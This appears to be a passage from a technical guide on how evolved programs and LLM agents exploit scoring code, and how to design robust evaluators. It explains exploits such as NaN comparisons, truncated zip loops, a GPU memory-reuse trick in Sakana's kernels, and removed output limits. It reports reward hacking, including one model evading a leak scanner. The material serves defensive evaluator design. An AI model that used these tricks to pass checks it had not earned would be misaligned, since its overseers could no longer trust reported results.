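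Retraining a judge can teach it to reject known worthless answers. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the ten worthless answers, and the smaller judge still agreed closely with human graders. Removing the question from the judge's prompt also helped substantially. But ten or 14 strings are a tiny sample of what an evolutionary search can produce, and a search that trains against a judge can find others that it accepts. These judges also give only yes-or-no verdicts, with no partial credit.

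### Two faults in the scoring code

Even a well-chosen formula can give a false pass if the code handles unusual values badly. In this pseudocode, the evaluator fails a candidate if its error is too large:

```
error = mean_squared_error(output, reference)
if error > tolerance:
    return FAIL
return PASS
```

Floating-point arithmetic has a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for undefined results such as 0/0. The comparison "NaN > x" is false for every number x. If the output contains even one NaN, the error is NaN, so the test "error > tolerance" is false and the candidate passes. Correlation can produce NaN even when the output contains none, because the formula divides zero by zero when the output is constant.

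Reversing the test fixes the fault. The evaluator should return a pass if error ≤ tolerance and a fail otherwise. A NaN error then fails, because NaN ≤ tolerance is also false.

NaN can also disrupt selection when there is no pass mark. Suppose the tournament code takes the first candidate as the provisional winner and replaces it only if a later one has a higher score. A candidate that scores NaN then wins whenever it comes first, however good the others are. In tournaments of three it comes first a third of the time, so it leaves about as many descendants as an average candidate. Skipping NaN values when averaging over test cases is no better, because a program can then return NaN on the hard cases and be scored only on the easy ones.

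The other fault concerns lists of different lengths. Python's `zip` function, which pairs the items of two lists, stops at the end of the shorter one:

```
mismatches = 0
for a, b in zip(output, reference):
    if a != b:
        mismatches = mismatches + 1
return mismatches
```

An empty output produces no pairs, so it has no mismatches and scores perfectly. For the reference (2, 5, 9), the output (2) also scores perfectly. The one-way comparison in the deletion example didn't have this fault, because its loop ran over the whole reference.

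The evaluator should compare the lengths before it compares the items. In Python 3.10 and later, `zip(output, reference, strict=True)` raises an error if the lengths differ. Averaging the mismatches over the pairs doesn't help. For an empty output the average is 0/0, which some numerical libraries return as NaN, and the empty output may then pass because of the NaN fault.

### MadEvolve and the average over scales

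Averaging several similarities into one score lets a program raise its score by improving one at the expense of another. Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026) encountered this problem in *MadEvolve*, where they used LLMs to evolve programs that reconstruct a map of matter in the early universe from a simulated map of matter today. Cosmologists use such reconstructions to measure the traces of early sound waves, which appear mainly in large structures.

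The evaluator compared each program's map with the true early map. It split both maps into waves of different lengths and calculated a correlation r(k) for each wavenumber k, where a small k corresponds to a long wave and so to a large structure. The fitness was the plain average of r(k) over all scales. The search found programs that were marginally more accurate on small structures but lost much of their accuracy on large ones. These programs scored high but were scientifically useless.

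For example, suppose there are 20 equally weighted bands of k. A program that loses 0.15 in each of the five bands for large structures and gains 0.06 in each of the other 15 raises its average score by 0.0075.

Li and colleagues added a penalty based on the worst loss. The new score was

(average of r(k) for k from 0.01 to 0.5) − 10 × (largest drop below the baseline)

where the baseline is the r(k) of an existing algorithm, and the drop is the largest in any of eight bands with k below 0.2. If no band gets worse, the penalty is zero. In the invented example it would be 1.5, which far outweighs the gain of 0.0075. They also put the baseline values and the penalty in the prompt, so the language model had the exact scoring rule when it wrote its changes.

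They report that the penalty effectively eliminated the exploit. The search scored programs on a single simulation, and they then tested the winners on nine others. When the search started from the standard method, the average correlation rose from 0.752 to 0.924. The correlation on large structures also rose, from 0.988 to 0.996, so the program no longer improved its average by doing worse on large structures.

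A second run started from a stronger, iterative method and raised the average from 0.933 to 0.959. The winning program left waves with k below 0.21, just past the edge of the protected range, unchanged. However, the point-by-point correlation between the two maps, which was not part of the score, fell from 0.660 to 0.639. One possible reason is that scaling the strength of all waves of one length by the same factor changes the point-by-point correlation but not r(k). The loss is small and may not matter for studying sound waves, but the penalty, which covered only some bands, did not prevent it.

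### The evolved radio

Choosing a similarity measure includes choosing how long to measure. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady 25,000 cycles per second. The search connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches, without the capacitors that normally set the timing.

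The evaluator tested real circuits, not simulations. It let each one settle for 5 milliseconds and then took 20 samples at intervals of 100 microseconds, so it measured for 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles of the target signal. With a for the average strength (amplitude) of the output and f for its average frequency, the fitness was

a + c · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where c is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in the sample. The ratio f_min/f_max rewards a steady frequency, and the last factor is largest when f is exactly on target. If f was 60 Hz or less, a circuit received only a, because the evaluator might have been picking up the hum of the mains supply.

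The term *a* rewarded any strong output, even noise, so that the search had something to select at the start. Layzell had first tried rewarding only oscillation, but that left nothing to select, because transistors oscillate only under precise conditions that random circuits almost never meet.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency and with an output of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. On an oscilloscope, their signals measured only 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits had apparently become radios that amplified signals from nearby computers. The signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The circuit board's copper tracks served as the aerial, connected to an open switch with a very high resistance.

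*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) gives the same figures. The retelling by Dharna and colleagues describes a single circuit with a near-perfect score, but both first-hand accounts describe several circuits and report only that their fitness was high. The explanation is an inference, though a good one, because the output voltage of many of the failed circuits rose when someone brought a hand near them, as one would expect of a circuit with a very sensitive input.

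Bird and Layzell's standard for a successful oscillator required 100 millivolts, which would have excluded all of these weak signals, but the fitness function rewarded signals well below that level. They considered the radio a discovery in its own right because the search had built a sensor that nobody had designed, though it was an exploit for anyone who needed an oscillator.

### What the remedies cost

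A validity gate, a yes-or-no check before scoring, can reject empty or constant outputs. Changing the score can also remove the advantage of trivial outputs, but each such change loses some of the guidance that made similarity useful.

#### Subtracting a baseline

If s is a candidate's score, s₀ is the best score of a trivial output and 1 is a perfect score, the corrected score is

(s − s₀)/(1 − s₀)

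A blank image with 95% agreement now gets 0, and the shape in the wrong place gets −1. Scores are easier to interpret because 95% agreement no longer looks impressive. On a single test case, however, the ranking doesn't change, so the search would still favor the blank image over the misplaced shape.

The ranking can change when a score averages over several cases. Suppose one image is 5% white and another is 50% white. Program C draws the first image perfectly and leaves the second blank. Program D leaves the first blank and gets 80% of the pixels right in the second.

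| | C, raw | C, corrected | D, raw | D, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% white | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 50% white | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.3 |

D has the higher raw average, mostly because of an image it didn't draw, while C has the higher corrected average. The correction also makes the score more sensitive to noise. When the baseline is 0.95, it multiplies every difference in the score by 20, including accidental ones. Some designers also set all negative values to zero. The misplaced shape then ties with the blank image instead of losing to it, but a near miss also gets the same score as a hopeless program if both are below the baseline.

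#### Taking the worst of several measures

Different measures usually have different degenerate solutions, so a trivial output that does well on one may do badly on another. For the target (1, 2, 3, 4), fitness could be the lower of the correlation and the baseline-corrected squared error, which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by 1.25. The output (101, 102, 103, 104) has a correlation of 1 but a corrected score of −7,999. The constant 2.5 gets a fitness of 0 if the evaluator counts an undefined correlation as 0. A real attempt at the target, (2, 1, 4, 3), gets 0.2, the highest of the three.

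The drawback of using the minimum is that only the worst measure affects the result. If a program has scores of 0.2 and 0.6, raising the 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't increase its fitness, even if this is a necessary step towards the solution. Adding a small fraction of the average to the minimum rewards such steps slightly, but it also lets programs offset a loss on one measure with a gain on another again, within limits set by that fraction. The MadEvolve penalty is another compromise, which keeps the average as the main score and uses the worst case only when a program falls below the baseline.

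A weighted sum gives more guidance, and its weights determine how much a program can gain by neglecting one part. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, used one to evolve programs that reorder tables so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier work. The score was 0.95 times the share of text that the model could reuse, plus 0.05/(1 + running time). Speed could therefore add at most 0.05 to the score, about as much as 5 percentage points of reuse. The search produced a program about three times as fast as the published method, with a similar rate of reuse.

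In another task, Cheng and colleagues gave equal weight to a program's speed and how evenly it spread work over several processors. A fast program could have earned up to half the total score while spreading the work badly, but the best program was 13 times as fast as a strong existing one and spread the work just as evenly. A sum that allows a bad trade doesn't always produce one, but a designer can calculate the worst possible trade before the run. Cheng and colleagues also recommend a smooth score. Taking the minimum works against this because what it rewards changes abruptly when a different measure becomes the worst.

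#### Weighting by region or scale

For the image, the designer can score the white and black regions separately and average the two results, so that 500 white pixels count as much as 9,500 black ones. A stricter alternative, often called intersection over union, divides the number of pixels that are white in both images by the number that are white in at least one.

| Output | Pixel agreement | White and black weighted equally | Intersection over union |
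|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| All white | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Right shape, clear of its place | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Right shape, overlapping by a quarter | 92.5% | 61% | 14% |

With equal weights, the shape scores higher than a blank image once it overlaps its proper place by more than 5%, instead of 50%. Intersection over union rewards any overlap, but an all-white image still scores higher than a shape that is completely out of place. None of the three measures indicates which way to move such a shape. Adding a penalty for the distance between the centres of the two white regions would do so, but that penalty can't be the whole score, because a single white pixel in the right spot would avoid it entirely.

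Weights also require the designer to know which parts matter, and a program can get the low-weighted parts wrong with little loss of fitness. Li and colleagues could write their penalty because cosmologists already knew which scales carry the signal.

#### Measuring for longer

In the oscillator experiment, the reward for noise created the loophole but also got the search started, so removing it would have brought back the original problem. Sampling for longer would probably have been better. The radio signals fluctuated, so a longer sample would have caught a wider range of frequencies and lowered their f_min/f_max ratio, while a true oscillator would have kept its score. But sampling for 20 milliseconds instead of 2 would have raised the time per circuit, including settling time, from about 7 milliseconds to 25, so the search could have tested fewer than a third as many circuits in the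 same time.

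## Keeping the reference and the scorer out of reach

A good similarity measure gives no protection if a candidate can change the reference or the scoring code. GenProg's candidate could delete its reference because it had write access to the file. The usual defence is to run each candidate in an environment that holds only the test inputs and score its output elsewhere.

### GenProg's accidents

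Weimer lists other ways GenProg's candidates damaged their surroundings. Some killed the parent shell, the process that had started them. Some slept forever, which got past a check for infinite loops because the check measured processor use and a sleeping program uses almost none. Others requested memory in an endless loop until it ran out, and Linux responded by killing GenProg itself. Others sent developers so much email that Amazon, whose rented computers ran the experiments, warned the researchers about spam.

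GenProg only rearranges existing code, so the statements that sent the mail were presumably already in the original program. A mutation only had to move one into a loop or delete the condition that guarded it.

Other candidates raised their scores by crashing. When a program ends on Unix, the operating system reports a status number. An ordinary exit with error code 1 gives a status of 256, while a crash from an invalid memory access can give 11. If the evaluator divides the status by 256 and drops the remainder, it recovers the error code 1 but turns the crash into 0, which means success. Weimer reports a mismatch of this kind between GenProg and the test suite of the programming language PHP. GenProg's "repair" always crashed, and the evaluator counted each crash as a passed test.

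Schulte and colleagues ran their assembly programs in a virtual machine, but the compiler and assembler often stalled on mutated code without reporting an error. The researchers therefore set an eight-second limit on this step and on every test. Some candidates also ignored the standard signals to stop. The results cover only the seven programs whose candidates the researchers could control, so they exclude atris and flex.

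### The isolation procedure

The pseudocode below puts the steps in order. The "store" contains the references, and no candidate can reach it.

```
function evaluate(candidate, inputs, store):
    if hashes(store) differ from the recorded hashes:
        stop the search
    env = new environment without network access,
          with limits on memory and number of processes
    copy the candidate and the inputs into env
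    raw = run the candidate in env for at most T seconds
    destroy env
    if hashes(store) differ from the recorded hashes:
        stop the search
    if the candidate crashed, timed out or left no output:
        return WORST_SCORE
    output = read raw as plain data of the expected type and size
    if this fails:
        return WORST_SCORE
    return -distance(output, references in store)
```

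#### A fresh environment for each candidate

A disposable environment stops one candidate from changing the scores of the next, as the deletion did. It also limits the damage from most of GenProg's accidents. A candidate can't kill a shell outside its own environment, a memory limit makes the operating system kill the candidate instead of the search, and a candidate without network access can't send mail. Destroying the environment also ends any background processes the candidate left running.

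Isolating each candidate adds startup time. A container, which isolates a program but shares the host's operating system, often starts in about a second. A full virtual machine usually takes longer but gives stronger protection, because a candidate would have to break out of a second operating system. One extra second for each of 40,000 candidates adds about 11 hours on one machine, or about 7 minutes on 100 machines. For a GPU kernel that takes a minute to compile, the extra second adds less than 2%.

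If all the tests of one candidate share an environment, the candidate can still carry information from one test to the next. For example, it could count the tests and exploit their order. Creating a new environment for every test prevents this but multiplies the startup time by the number of tests.

#### References in a separate place

Keeping the references on another machine or under another user account stops a candidate from deleting them, overwriting them or copying them into its output. A separate process alone is not enough, because processes under the same account can usually delete each other's files.

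Keeping the references out of reach takes almost no time when they are stored files. If the evaluator calculates them with a trusted program, it can do so once per input and save the results, which is faster than recalculating them for every candidate. The trusted program must also stay out of reach, or a candidate can call it to get the reference output.

#### Plain data in and out

The candidate should receive only the inputs, without file names or test numbers that hint at the answer. Its output should be serialised, meaning converted to plain bytes that represent numbers or text, before it leaves the environment. The scorer then builds its own list from those bytes. Serialising the output would have stopped the AlphaEvolve program that redefined the length of a list, because the redefined list would never have reached the scorer.

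Loading data in Python's pickle format can run code, so a scorer that accepts pickled output gives the candidate a way to run code in the scorer's process. JSON text or raw arrays of numbers avoid this problem. The evaluator should also limit the size of the output so that a candidate can't exhaust the scorer's memory.

The time grows with the amount of data. At one gigabyte per second, a short text takes microseconds and an array of 100 megabytes takes a tenth of a second.

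#### Comparison outside the candidate's process

Python lets running code replace almost any function in its own process, including the one that calculates the distance. A candidate that shares a process with the scorer can therefore make every distance zero without reading or changing any file. Moving the comparison to a separate process prevents this. The calculation takes no longer there, and keeping the scoring process running between candidates avoids restarting it for each one.

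#### Hashes before and after

A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. Checking the references, inputs and scoring code against their recorded hashes catches tampering that got past the other steps, as well as mistakes such as a colleague editing a file during a run. The recorded hashes must be stored where candidates can't change them.

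The check after each candidate should come before the comparison, so that the scorer never uses a damaged reference. Hashing a one-megabyte file takes a few milliseconds. For very large references, checking once per batch saves time, but a mismatch then makes every score in the batch suspect. Checks before and after a run also can't detect a file that a candidate changed and then restored, so separation is still necessary.

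#### Failures that count as failures

A pass should require complete, readable output and not just the absence of an error message, because the crashing PHP programs produced no error message either. A candidate that crashes or times out should get the worst score, but the search should stop if the reference is missing or the scorer itself crashes.

The time limit should measure elapsed time, not processor time, so that it also ends programs that sleep. It should also cover compilation. Weimer notes that his team had prepared for infinite loops in tests but not in compilation, where they can occur if a program, such as a language interpreter, is used to build itself. When time runs out, the evaluator should destroy the whole environment instead of relying on the candidate to exit.

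Candidates that hang slow down evaluation. Schulte and colleagues typically used six tests per program, so a candidate that hung on all of them would take 48 seconds. If 5% of candidates do this, they add an average of 2.4 seconds per candidate evaluated. Stopping at the first timeout reduces this to 0.4 seconds, but the candidate then loses any partial credit for the remaining tests. A short time limit also rejects correct programs that are slow or that happen to run on a busy machine.

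### The AI CUDA Engineer

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Neural networks spend most of their running time in these kernels, so faster ones save money. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that evolves kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. The system's evaluator gave some candidates high scores for work the reference program had done.

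*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes the search, which used 250 tasks from KernelBench, a collection of neural network operations written in PyTorch, a widely used software library. Each kernel first had to pass a similarity test by matching PyTorch's result, the reference, within a tolerance. The search then scored the kernels that passed by their speed and favored the fastest.

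Lange and colleagues reported a median speedup of 1.34 times over PyTorch across all 250 tasks, and of 1.52 times on the 186 tasks where the kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch. The paper's results page lists far larger speedups for single tasks, including up to 381 times for instance normalisation and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices.

Outside users soon tried the kernels. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, describes one user who measured a threefold slowdown. OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer found a subtle error in the original code and pointed out that two benchmark runs had given very different results. The paper had a similar warning sign. In its experiments comparing search settings, the best kernel for lower triangular matrices was about 4.5 times as fast as PyTorch, not 147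 times.

By 24 February, four days after the date on the paper, Sakana had issued a statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025). Sakana said that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let kernels avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", and that the system could find other exploits in the tasks. Sakana apologised and said it had made the evaluator more robust.

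#### How a kernel can return an answer it never calculated

Sakana's statement doesn't explain its memory exploit, but *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the Stanford lab behind the benchmark, Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a common memory exploit. The candidate does nothing, and the evaluator reads the candidate's output from memory that still holds the correct answer. This pseudocode shows one way this can happen.

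```
expected = copy_to_main_memory(reference(x))  # releases graphics memory
output   = allocate(size of expected)         # may get the same block back
candidate(x, output)                          # does nothing
compare(output, expected)                     # finds no difference
```

PyTorch keeps released blocks of graphics memory and reuses them without clearing them, because clearing takes time. If a candidate allocates an output of the same size as the reference, it may get the block that held the reference. It can then pass by returning the block's old contents, without reading a file or breaking any operating system rule.

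Such a kernel also has a strong advantage in the search. Lange, Prasad and colleagues put up to five correct kernels in each prompt, ordered from slowest to fastest, so that the language model could learn from the progression. A kernel that does nothing is faster than any kernel that does the work, so once it passes the correctness check, it goes last in the list, as the best example to imitate.

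According to Halfacree, Sakana had already thrown out some early results because of a similar exploit, in which the system reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. The later exploit suggests that removing individual cheating kernels, or closing one route to the old results, was not enough.

Running the candidate and the reference in separate processes would prevent the exploit in the pseudocode, because the candidate would then get its memory from its own pool. It is easier to run the candidate before the reference, so that the answer does not exist yet. This works only if each run uses new inputs, since an answer from an earlier run may still be in memory. The evaluator can also fill the memory with NaN values beforehand. If the candidate doesn't write to its output, the output will then contain NaN, and the candidate will fail as long as the comparison treats NaN as an error.

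Speed measurements make isolation harder. Copying data between processes can take much longer than running the kernel, so the evaluator should copy the inputs before it starts the clock and the outputs after it stops. It must also wait for the graphics processor to finish before stopping the clock, because the call that starts a kernel returns before the work is done. The candidate can tamper with a clock inside its own process, but a clock outside also measures communication time. Running the kernel 10,000 times on varying inputs and timing the whole batch from outside makes this overhead negligible.

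The Scaling Intelligence Lab also advises checking whether a claimed speed makes sense. The H100 processor that Sakana used can move about 3.3 terabytes per second to and from its main memory. A kernel that has to move 100 megabytes therefore needs about 30 microseconds, and if its measured time is 2 microseconds, it has almost certainly skipped the work.

#### The corrected speedups

Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, soon lowered the estimated speedup from up to 100 times to between 1.1 and 2 times. He said preliminary results put the gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises an interview with Nikkei Asia.

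In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published a fuller correction, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a revised version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they removed the tasks they considered flawed. These figures come from new kernels, so they don't show how many of the February kernels were faulty.

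They also can't be compared directly with the February figures, which were medians. A single kernel with a fake 120x speedup raises the average speedup across 200 tasks by about 0.6 but hardly changes the median. This is why the February medians looked modest even though some individual claims were absurd.

Lange, Sun and colleagues list 88 of the 200 tasks as flawed. If 3.13 and 1.49 are plain averages over the 200 original tasks and the 112 remaining ones, the kernels for the flawed tasks had an average speedup of about 5.2 times. The February paper highlighted four kernels for tasks that combine several operations, with speedups of 7 to 85 times over PyTorch. All four tasks are on the list, as is the multiplication of lower triangular matrices. Instance normalisation, for which the claimed speedup was 381 times, is not on the list, so flawed tasks do not explain every extreme result.

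They excluded tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, because rounding errors can then be as large as the answer. They also excluded tasks whose outputs were nearly uniform or barely changed with the inputs. Most of the excluded tasks were ones that a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had identified as having wasteful PyTorch code.

Their replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input shapes and sets of starting values, whereas KernelBench used one input configuration per task. It also measures running time in more than one way. On it, the best speedups for ordinary forward passes were about 2.5 times.

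Because compiling and testing a kernel takes at least a minute, Lange, Sun and colleagues also had language models read each kernel first and reject likely failures. These checkers were right 82% of the time about compilation errors, 80% about memory errors and 73% about numerical errors. With their help, the share of valid kernels in the forward calculations rose from 55–70% to 80–85%. The checkers save time, but they make too many mistakes to replace testing on the hardware.

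#### How often kernels cheat

Sakana did not say how many kernels in the February archive had used the memory exploit, and that number can't be inferred from the number of flawed tasks. The archive contained 30,615 kernels, of which the evaluator had labelled 17,481 correct. Those labels can't be used to count the cheating kernels, because the exploit made the evaluator label incorrect kernels as correct.

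Estimating the rate of cheating requires scoring the same programs again with an evaluator that the search did not use. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) takes this approach with thousands of runs by three frontier models, on GPU kernels and other algorithms. The agents see only a score that takes little compute, and a separate set of realistic tasks then tests whether the code improved. The measured rate depends on the evaluator as well as the model, because a benchmark with an open memory exploit will produce more cheating than one without.

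Models have attacked the evaluation machinery outside kernel benchmarks too, on realistic tasks that could be solved honestly. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports a growing number of such cases on GSO, a benchmark in which models have to speed up existing software.

### What the evolving model may read and write

In LLM-driven program evolution, the language model that writes the candidates also needs safeguards against misuse, because the feedback that helps it fix mistakes may include the answers. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the model broad read access but very narrow write access.

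Evo-Bench measures how well a language model can improve a harness, the program that supplies another model with tools, instructions and memory. The model improving the harness may read the expected answers, the scores and the full records of earlier attempts on 160 practice tasks. It may write only to the harness and a scratch folder.

Each time the harness runs, it starts in a fresh workspace with a read-only copy of its own code. The evaluator gives it the tasks without the answers or the scoring fields. The scoring code, the task lists and the count of attempts used stay on the host machine. The few seconds of preparation add little time, since a single attempt at a task may last up to an hour.

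A model that has read the answers can still write them into the harness, which then carries them into the isolated workspace. File permissions can't prevent this, because the model is supposed to edit the harness. Huang and colleagues therefore scan the harness code and the records of its runs for leaked answers. They also take the final score from 448 other tasks, for which the evolving model never sees answers or results. Stricter limits on which code the model may edit would reduce the risk further.

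A model can also get around the barrier through the internet. Blocking access would be simplest, but some of the tasks require web searches, so Huang and colleagues scan what the search tools return for known answer keys and benchmark files. If such material reaches the model solving the task, the attempt scores zero, but a failed search for it carries no penalty.

This kind of scanner misses material that a model has reworded or encoded, so they also had an AI system review the complete records of every run. The review found that one of the nine models, MiniMax M3, had tried to evade the scanner. They set the affected scores to zero and recalculated that model's result.

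Evo-Bench also scored a mass failure correctly. The model Qwen3.6-27B added a faulty checking step to its harness, which then crashed on 159 of the 160 practice tasks. The score fell to 0.3 out of 100, after an earlier best of 49.7. If Evo-Bench had contained the status error from GenProg's PHP experiments, the same crashes could have produced a nearly perfect score.

### Worthless outputs with honest scores

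Isolation protects the references r_i and the measure d in the formula f(p) = −Σ d(p(x_i), r_i), but it doesn't change which outputs make d small. Even in a perfectly sealed environment, GenProg's empty list would pass the sorting test, and the program that always reports zero errors would still score −3 on the four logs.

Isolation also can't correct an unfair comparison. One kernel from Lange, Sun and colleagues multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The kernel correctly scales each row once and runs 51 times as fast as the PyTorch code. But the PyTorch code performs a full matrix multiplication, zeros included, so most of the speedup comes from avoiding the reference's unnecessary work.

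Their most extreme example, with a speedup of 124 times, returns a constant. The task performs a long calculation (a three-dimensional convolution and an average) and then applies softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. For numbers z_1 to z_n, the i-th share is

e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n))

But at this point in the task, each list contains only one number, so its share is always e^z/e^z = 1. The remaining steps turn this 1 into another fixed number. The kernel writes that number directly and never uses the result of the convolution, which PyTorch calculates in full. Testing more inputs would not expose the shortcut, because the constant is the correct answer for all of them, so Lange, Sun and colleagues had to remove the task.

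## Setting rules for outputs and edits

GenProg's empty list passed the sorting tests because none of them compared the output's length with the input's. A validity gate runs checks like this before the evaluator measures similarity, and an output that fails one gets no score. A designer can also set rules for the search, such as which lines of a program it may change.

### Checks before the score

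In the memory-saving task from Poudel and colleagues, each program gives every token of a text an importance score and then returns the positions of the tokens to keep. A gate for this task could work as follows:

```
function validate(scores, kept, n_tokens, budget):
    if scores or kept is not a plain array of numbers:  return "invalid: type"
    if either array has more than one dimension:        return "invalid: shape"
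    if length(scores) != n_tokens:                      return "invalid: length"
    if any score is NaN or infinite:                    return "invalid: not finite"
    if length(kept) != budget:                          return "invalid: budget"
    if any position is not a whole number
       from 0 to n_tokens - 1:                          return "invalid: range"
    if any position occurs twice:                       return "invalid: repeat"
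    return "valid"
```

The type check comes first because the later checks call functions such as `length`, which could run the candidate's own code, as happened with the AlphaEvolve program that redefined the length of a list. The range check is needed because Python reads position −1 as the last item instead of reporting an error. The check for repeats stops a program from reaching the required number by repeating one position. The evaluator must take `n_tokens` and `budget` from its own records, since a candidate could change any object it receives. It should also measure running time and memory from outside the candidate and treat a breach of either limit like a failed check.

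A failed check should return "invalid" rather than a low score, because a program with a low score can still become a parent. If all three candidates in a tournament failed the check, one of them still wins. OpenEvolve sorts its archive into cells by program length and by how much the code differs from other programs, and a program that reaches an empty cell takes it regardless of score.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, suggests returning a score such as −10,000 for a failed check, which AlphaEvolve then ignores. This works only if every part of the system treats that number as a failure. If an evaluator averages scores over 100 test cases, and a program scores 90 on 99 of them and −10,000 on the last, the average is −10.9, which looks like an ordinary bad score. A separate valid-or-invalid field avoids this. The guide also recommends recording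 the type of failure, which helps the designer find faults in the gate later.

A gate needs minimums as well as maximums. In one task, Cheng and colleagues evolved programs to spread a language model's work over several processors. One candidate achieved a very even spread by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, the parts of the model that shared the work. The researchers then required at least one copy of every expert.

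### Why a penalty can fail

Some evaluators subtract a penalty from a program's score when it breaks a rule, rather than rejecting the program. Suppose a program may keep at most 100 of 1,000 tokens, and its score is the percentage of questions the language model then answers correctly. The evaluator subtracts w points for every 100 tokens above the limit.

| Program | Tokens kept | Correct answers | Fitness, w = 2 | Fitness, w = 3 | Fitness, w = 12 | With a gate |
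|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 | 70% | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Keeps twice the limit | 200 | 80% | 78 | 77 | 68 | invalid |
| Keeps everything | 1,000 | 95% | 77 | 68 | −13 | invalid |

With w = 2, both exploits beat the honest program. With w = 3, the program that keeps everything no longer beats it, but the one that keeps twice the limit still does.

In general, an exploit that gains g points by exceeding the limit by v units wins whenever w is less than g/v. The designer therefore needs to set w above the largest g/v of any exploit the search might find, but nobody knows that value before the run. Exploits are most likely to win at the start, when honest programs are weak. If the best honest program answers only 40% of the questions, the program that keeps 200 tokens beats it even with w = 12.

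Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that AlphaEvolve may score higher by ignoring a constraint that only carries a penalty. It recommends giving the penalty a much larger weight and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that such solutions are invalid. But that statement doesn't change the score. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* more safely recommends making correctness a hard gate and keeping it out of the reward. It reserves penalties for trade-offs, such as speed against cost, where the designer can repeat the search with several limits and compare the results.

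### Gates and stepping stones

The main objection to hard gates is that they discard useful intermediate programs. A program that keeps 101 tokens instead of 100 may contain a better scoring formula than any valid program, yet it scores zero, the same as a program that returns gibberish. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend giving invalid programs a reduced score instead.

They support this with an experiment in which OpenEvolve automatically tried to repair failed programs. In a task about ordering database transactions, repairing a program with a syntax error improved the final score by a factor of 1.1. In another task, a program that had hit a 600-second time limit ran in 2.6 seconds after repair and was the best program of the run.

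These cases are good evidence for keeping failed programs, but not for giving them a fitness score. Both programs became useful after a repair, but a search can send an invalid program back for repair without letting it compete. The failures were crashes and timeouts, which don't earn high scores by themselves, whereas an exploit scores so well that it may still rank first in the population after its score is reduced.

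A gate can check only the output's form and leave its quality to a continuous score. In the token task, the gate would require exactly 100 valid positions, but a program that chose poor ones would still get partial credit for the questions the model answered. This is compatible with the advice in Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* to use continuous scores.

The evaluator can sometimes remove the need for a rule. If candidates return only the importance scores, the evaluator can pick the 100 highest-scoring tokens itself. Then no candidate can keep too many, and a good formula can't fail because of a mistake in the selection code.

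There is little direct evidence on how much gates hurt performance. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open-source system for LLM-driven program evolution. According to Cheng and colleagues, the system breeds only from correct programs, while OpenEvolve has no such gate. They ran both systems on ten tasks with two language models each, and counted nine best results for OpenEvolve and eight for ShinkaEvolve. This is weak evidence because the systems differ in many other ways, but the gate didn't put ShinkaEvolve at an obvious disadvantage.

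### The two CacheCraft exploits

Poudel and colleagues call their method CacheCraft. The mutation that kept every token won two of four runs, each of 500 iterations. The winning programs scored 95.6 on RULER, a set of tests on long texts, while supposedly discarding 88% of the tokens. The language model scored 95.7 with its full memory, which was suspiciously close, so the researchers checked which tokens the programs had kept. The selection code looked like this:

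```
def select_tokens_to_keep(ctx):
    scores = ...                          # importance of each token
    k = ctx.cache_budget
    if k >= len(scores):
        return np.arange(len(scores))
    return np.argpartition(scores, -k)    # originally ended in [-k:]
```

The function `np.argpartition` rearranges the positions of all the tokens so that the k most important ones come last. For the scores (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5) and k = 2, it can return (2, 0, 3, 1), counting positions from 0. The slice `[-k:]` keeps only 3 and 1. Without the slice, the result contains all four positions. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the program returned 4,096 positions instead of 491, and the evaluator did not check how many it returned.

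Poudel and colleagues restored the slice in both programs and tested them again. The scores fell from 95.6 to 68.2 and 27.0. An existing method, ChunkKV, scores 69.2 under the same conditions, and the researchers' best program scores 84.6. The repaired programs may score so differently because the importance scores have no effect when a program keeps everything, so selection can't favor a good formula over a bad one. The program that scored 68.2 contained a fairly useful formula, as we would expect from the stepping-stone argument, but its earlier score didn't reflect this.

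The output rules, called the strengthened contract, require exactly the permitted number of positions, with no repeats and none outside the text. The evaluator checks these rules at every stage and records any violation as invalid output.

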